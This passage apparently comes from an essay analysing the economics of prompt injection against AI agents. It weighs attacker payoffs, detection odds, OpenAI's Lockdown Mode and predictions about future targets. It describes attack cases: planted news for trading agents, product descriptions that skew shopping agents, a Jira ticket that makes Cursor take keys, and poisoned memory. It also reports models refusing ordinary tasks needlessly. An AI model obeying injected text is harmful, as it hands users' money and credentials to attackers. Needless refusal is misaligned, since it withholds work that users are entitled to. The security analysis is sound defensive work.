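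A successful attack is worth only what the attacker gains from it, which can be much less than the harm done. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines false news items aimed at AI agents that trade shares. An item costs less than a cent to generate, and each extra victim costs the attacker nothing. In a simulation on past market data, each injected item made an agent place about $16,000 of orders. But the estimated profit from trading ahead of those orders was only about $10 per agent, so an attacker would need 200,000 agents reading the same news to make $2 million.

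A researched payload is worth paying for if it earns enough more than a generic one, and how long it keeps working can matter as much as its success rate. In the table, raising the success rate from 2% to 54% adds $5,200 per 10,000 emails. A criminal who sends that many every day, and keeps finding new agents, would earn an extra $26,000 if the vendor fixed the flaw after five days. If the fix took 120 days, roughly as long as EchoLeak's, the criminal would earn an extra $624,000.

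### When one target is worth the research

Now suppose the attacker wants to hijack one company's agent, which approves payments to suppliers, and would make $1 million by succeeding. In the earlier example, an email that had to get through several obstacles had about a 7% chance of working overall. A single email with that chance is worth about $70,000 to this attacker.

The attacker can try again until somebody notices. Suppose each email has a 7% chance of working and a 10% chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out. The chance that success comes first is

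0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.10) = 41%

The attack is then worth about $410,000 before costs. If someone reads the logs carefully and the chance of an alert rises to 30%, the attacker succeeds 19% of the time and the value falls to $190,000. If hardly anyone reads the logs and the chance of an alert falls to 1%, the value rises to $875,000. So being able to fail unnoticed can more than double the attack's value.

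These figures assume that each email has an independent chance of success, which is false if the agent has no payment tool. Still, a 41% chance at $1 million would justify months of an expert's time. It wouldn't justify spending $2 million unless the payment were worth nearly $4.9 million or the same method worked on five such companies. But if all five used the same hosted product, discovery of the attack at one company could end it at the others.

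### Agent defences modelled on phones

OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026, initially for organisations, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting shares its name and approach with the iPhone's, although *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't mention Apple. It is optional and removes features, and OpenAI designed it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It is therefore likely to have the same weakness as the phone settings, which is that people won't turn it on unless they know they are at risk.

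Apple's mode mainly blocks routes an attacker could use to reach the phone, such as message attachments and calls from strangers, while OpenAI's mainly blocks routes for sending data out. ChatGPT may still read a malicious document, but it can browse only stored copies of web pages, can't show images in its answers and loses its live connections to other services. The EchoLeak attack leaked data from Copilot through an image, a route that the image restriction closes in ChatGPT. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker has caused the model to try to send the data.

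An unattended agent can't give up as much functionality. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns off Agent Mode entirely, but a shop that relies on its support agent can't turn it off. The lamp shop can instead reduce v by setting its payment software to block any refund above $200, regardless of the model's output. Similarly, OpenAI lets workplace administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode.

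Signed payments offer less protection than they appear to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a signed mandate to record the intended purchase, but the model that interprets the user's wishes also writes the mandate. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in a product description to change how the agent ranks its options. The agent then produces a valid signature for the wrong product.

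Training a model to resist injection is more like Apple's memory protection, because it raises the cost of every attack. The attacks that still worked on Chen and colleagues' model mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task, much as Wu and colleagues' fault notices did. The training also relies on somebody telling the agent which text comes from an untrusted source. Chen and colleagues don't consider injection solved, and they note that some secure models refuse too much. On one set of ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 83.3%, and they attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to needless refusals. Owners who find an agent too cautious may choose one that refuses less, just as most iPhone owners leave Lockdown Mode off.

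### Predictions, and signs that would test them

If payloads stay this cheap to produce, mass criminals will probably treat injection as an extra feature of ordinary phishing and pay little for it separately. Phishing kits that include it at no extra charge would support this prediction, and so would a fall in the price of generators sold separately. A generator that sold steadily for tens of thousands of dollars would count against it, because good payloads would then have to be much scarcer than the cost of an automated search suggests. If sellers abandoned these tools while unattended agents were spreading, the most likely explanation would be that the attacks are unprofitable.

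If the phone cases are a guide, expensive private research will go into attacks that give valuable access and keep working for a long time. Agents that companies run themselves are likely targets, because no vendor can fix them all at once. Assistants with long-term memory are also likely targets. Brodt and colleagues explain that instructions planted in that memory can affect every later conversation, so one successful attack keeps working. The clearest confirmation would be an unpublished prompt injection that one group had used for months against a few organisations, or a broker publicly offering to buy attacks on a named agent. The prediction would look wrong if agents handled large payments for several years and the biggest thefts still relied on published techniques.

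Payloads should also concentrate on agents that can spend money or that hold credentials. A stolen credential can be worth more than a single payment because it may keep working after the owner has cleaned up the agent. Coding agents often hold credentials, and they were the targets in seven of the 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026 in Brodt and colleagues' review. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Zenity in which a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking software tasks, could make the coding tool Cursor take keys from a developer's files without any action by the developer. But researchers choose demonstrations where they expect to find serious flaws, and thieves may choose other targets.

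Among agents that can spend, attackers should prefer those with more freedom. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested injections on shopping agents whose users had given them such freedom, for example by telling them to buy whichever option the reviews recommended. Removing parts of that freedom from the user's request lowered the attackers' success rate by 11.81 and 16.67 percentage points. An owner who delegates the whole decision therefore increases p as well as v.

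Investigators can test this prediction with the payloads they find. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was still to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Requests for money and keys should outnumber such pranks as agents become able to fulfill them. If pranks and self-promotion still dominated after payment agents had become common, that would count against the prediction. Reports from victims would be better evidence than web searches, which miss attacks on a single company.

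### Objections to the comparison

The premium for zero-click phone exploits probably reflects, in large part, how few people can build them, whereas almost anyone can write an injection. Phone prices are therefore no guide to what a payload will cost. Project Zero's chain took roughly 18 weeks of work, including preparation, far too little for labour alone to explain Crowdfense's $5 million offer for Android. Firewalls are a closer match for agents because usable flaws in them are also plentiful, and Crowdfense offers at most $100,000 for a firewall exploit.

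However, scarcity affects only what a seller can charge. An attacker still benefits when nobody has to click, whether the payload cost $2 million or nothing. If cheap attacks on agents become profitable, the number of attacks will therefore rise long before prices change.

Another objection is that people remain easier to fool than agents, which is Proofpoint's own guess about why criminals have changed so little. In the mass campaign, 9,900 of the 10,000 emails reach a person. If 0.5% of those people fall for the message and lose $100 each, the campaign earns $4,950 from people and $200 from agents. At these success rates, agents would have to read a fifth of the emails to bring in as much as people.

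The criminal doesn't have to choose, though, because one email can carry both a lure and a payload. The payload is worth adding unless it gets too many more emails blocked, and in this example the limit is reached when the hidden text causes filters to catch an extra 4% of messages. Spam filters that treat white text on a white background as suspicious could therefore remove the incentive to add it, even if agents still obeyed any hidden text that got through.

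Governments pay for most of the expensive phone exploits, and they may have little use for attacks on agents. Pegasus customers want access to a target's calls, location and microphone, which an office agent doesn't have, so a government that wants to overhear a conversation will keep buying phone spyware. Attackers also don't usually keep control of a hijacked agent, as they can with an infected phone.

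But some government customers mainly want email. According to a March 2025 US indictment cited by Ellis, the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. An agent with access to the whole mailbox could supply much of the same material, and Wu and colleagues' attack on such agents required only the victim's email address. At i-Soon's prices, a contractor would recover $2 million after breaking into 27 to 200 mailboxes, compared with 20,000 successful attacks at $100 each.

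Injection would still have to compete with other ways into a mailbox. Ellis argues that buyers care about the result and compare every exploit with its cheapest substitute, which for email is often a stolen password. Attackers used stolen credentials to get in in 16% of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated for its 2025 report. A contractor might turn to injection when a target's password is hard to steal or useless without a second login code. The contractor would sell its customer the mail, so the payload would not need its own price and the demand would not appear on a broker's price list.
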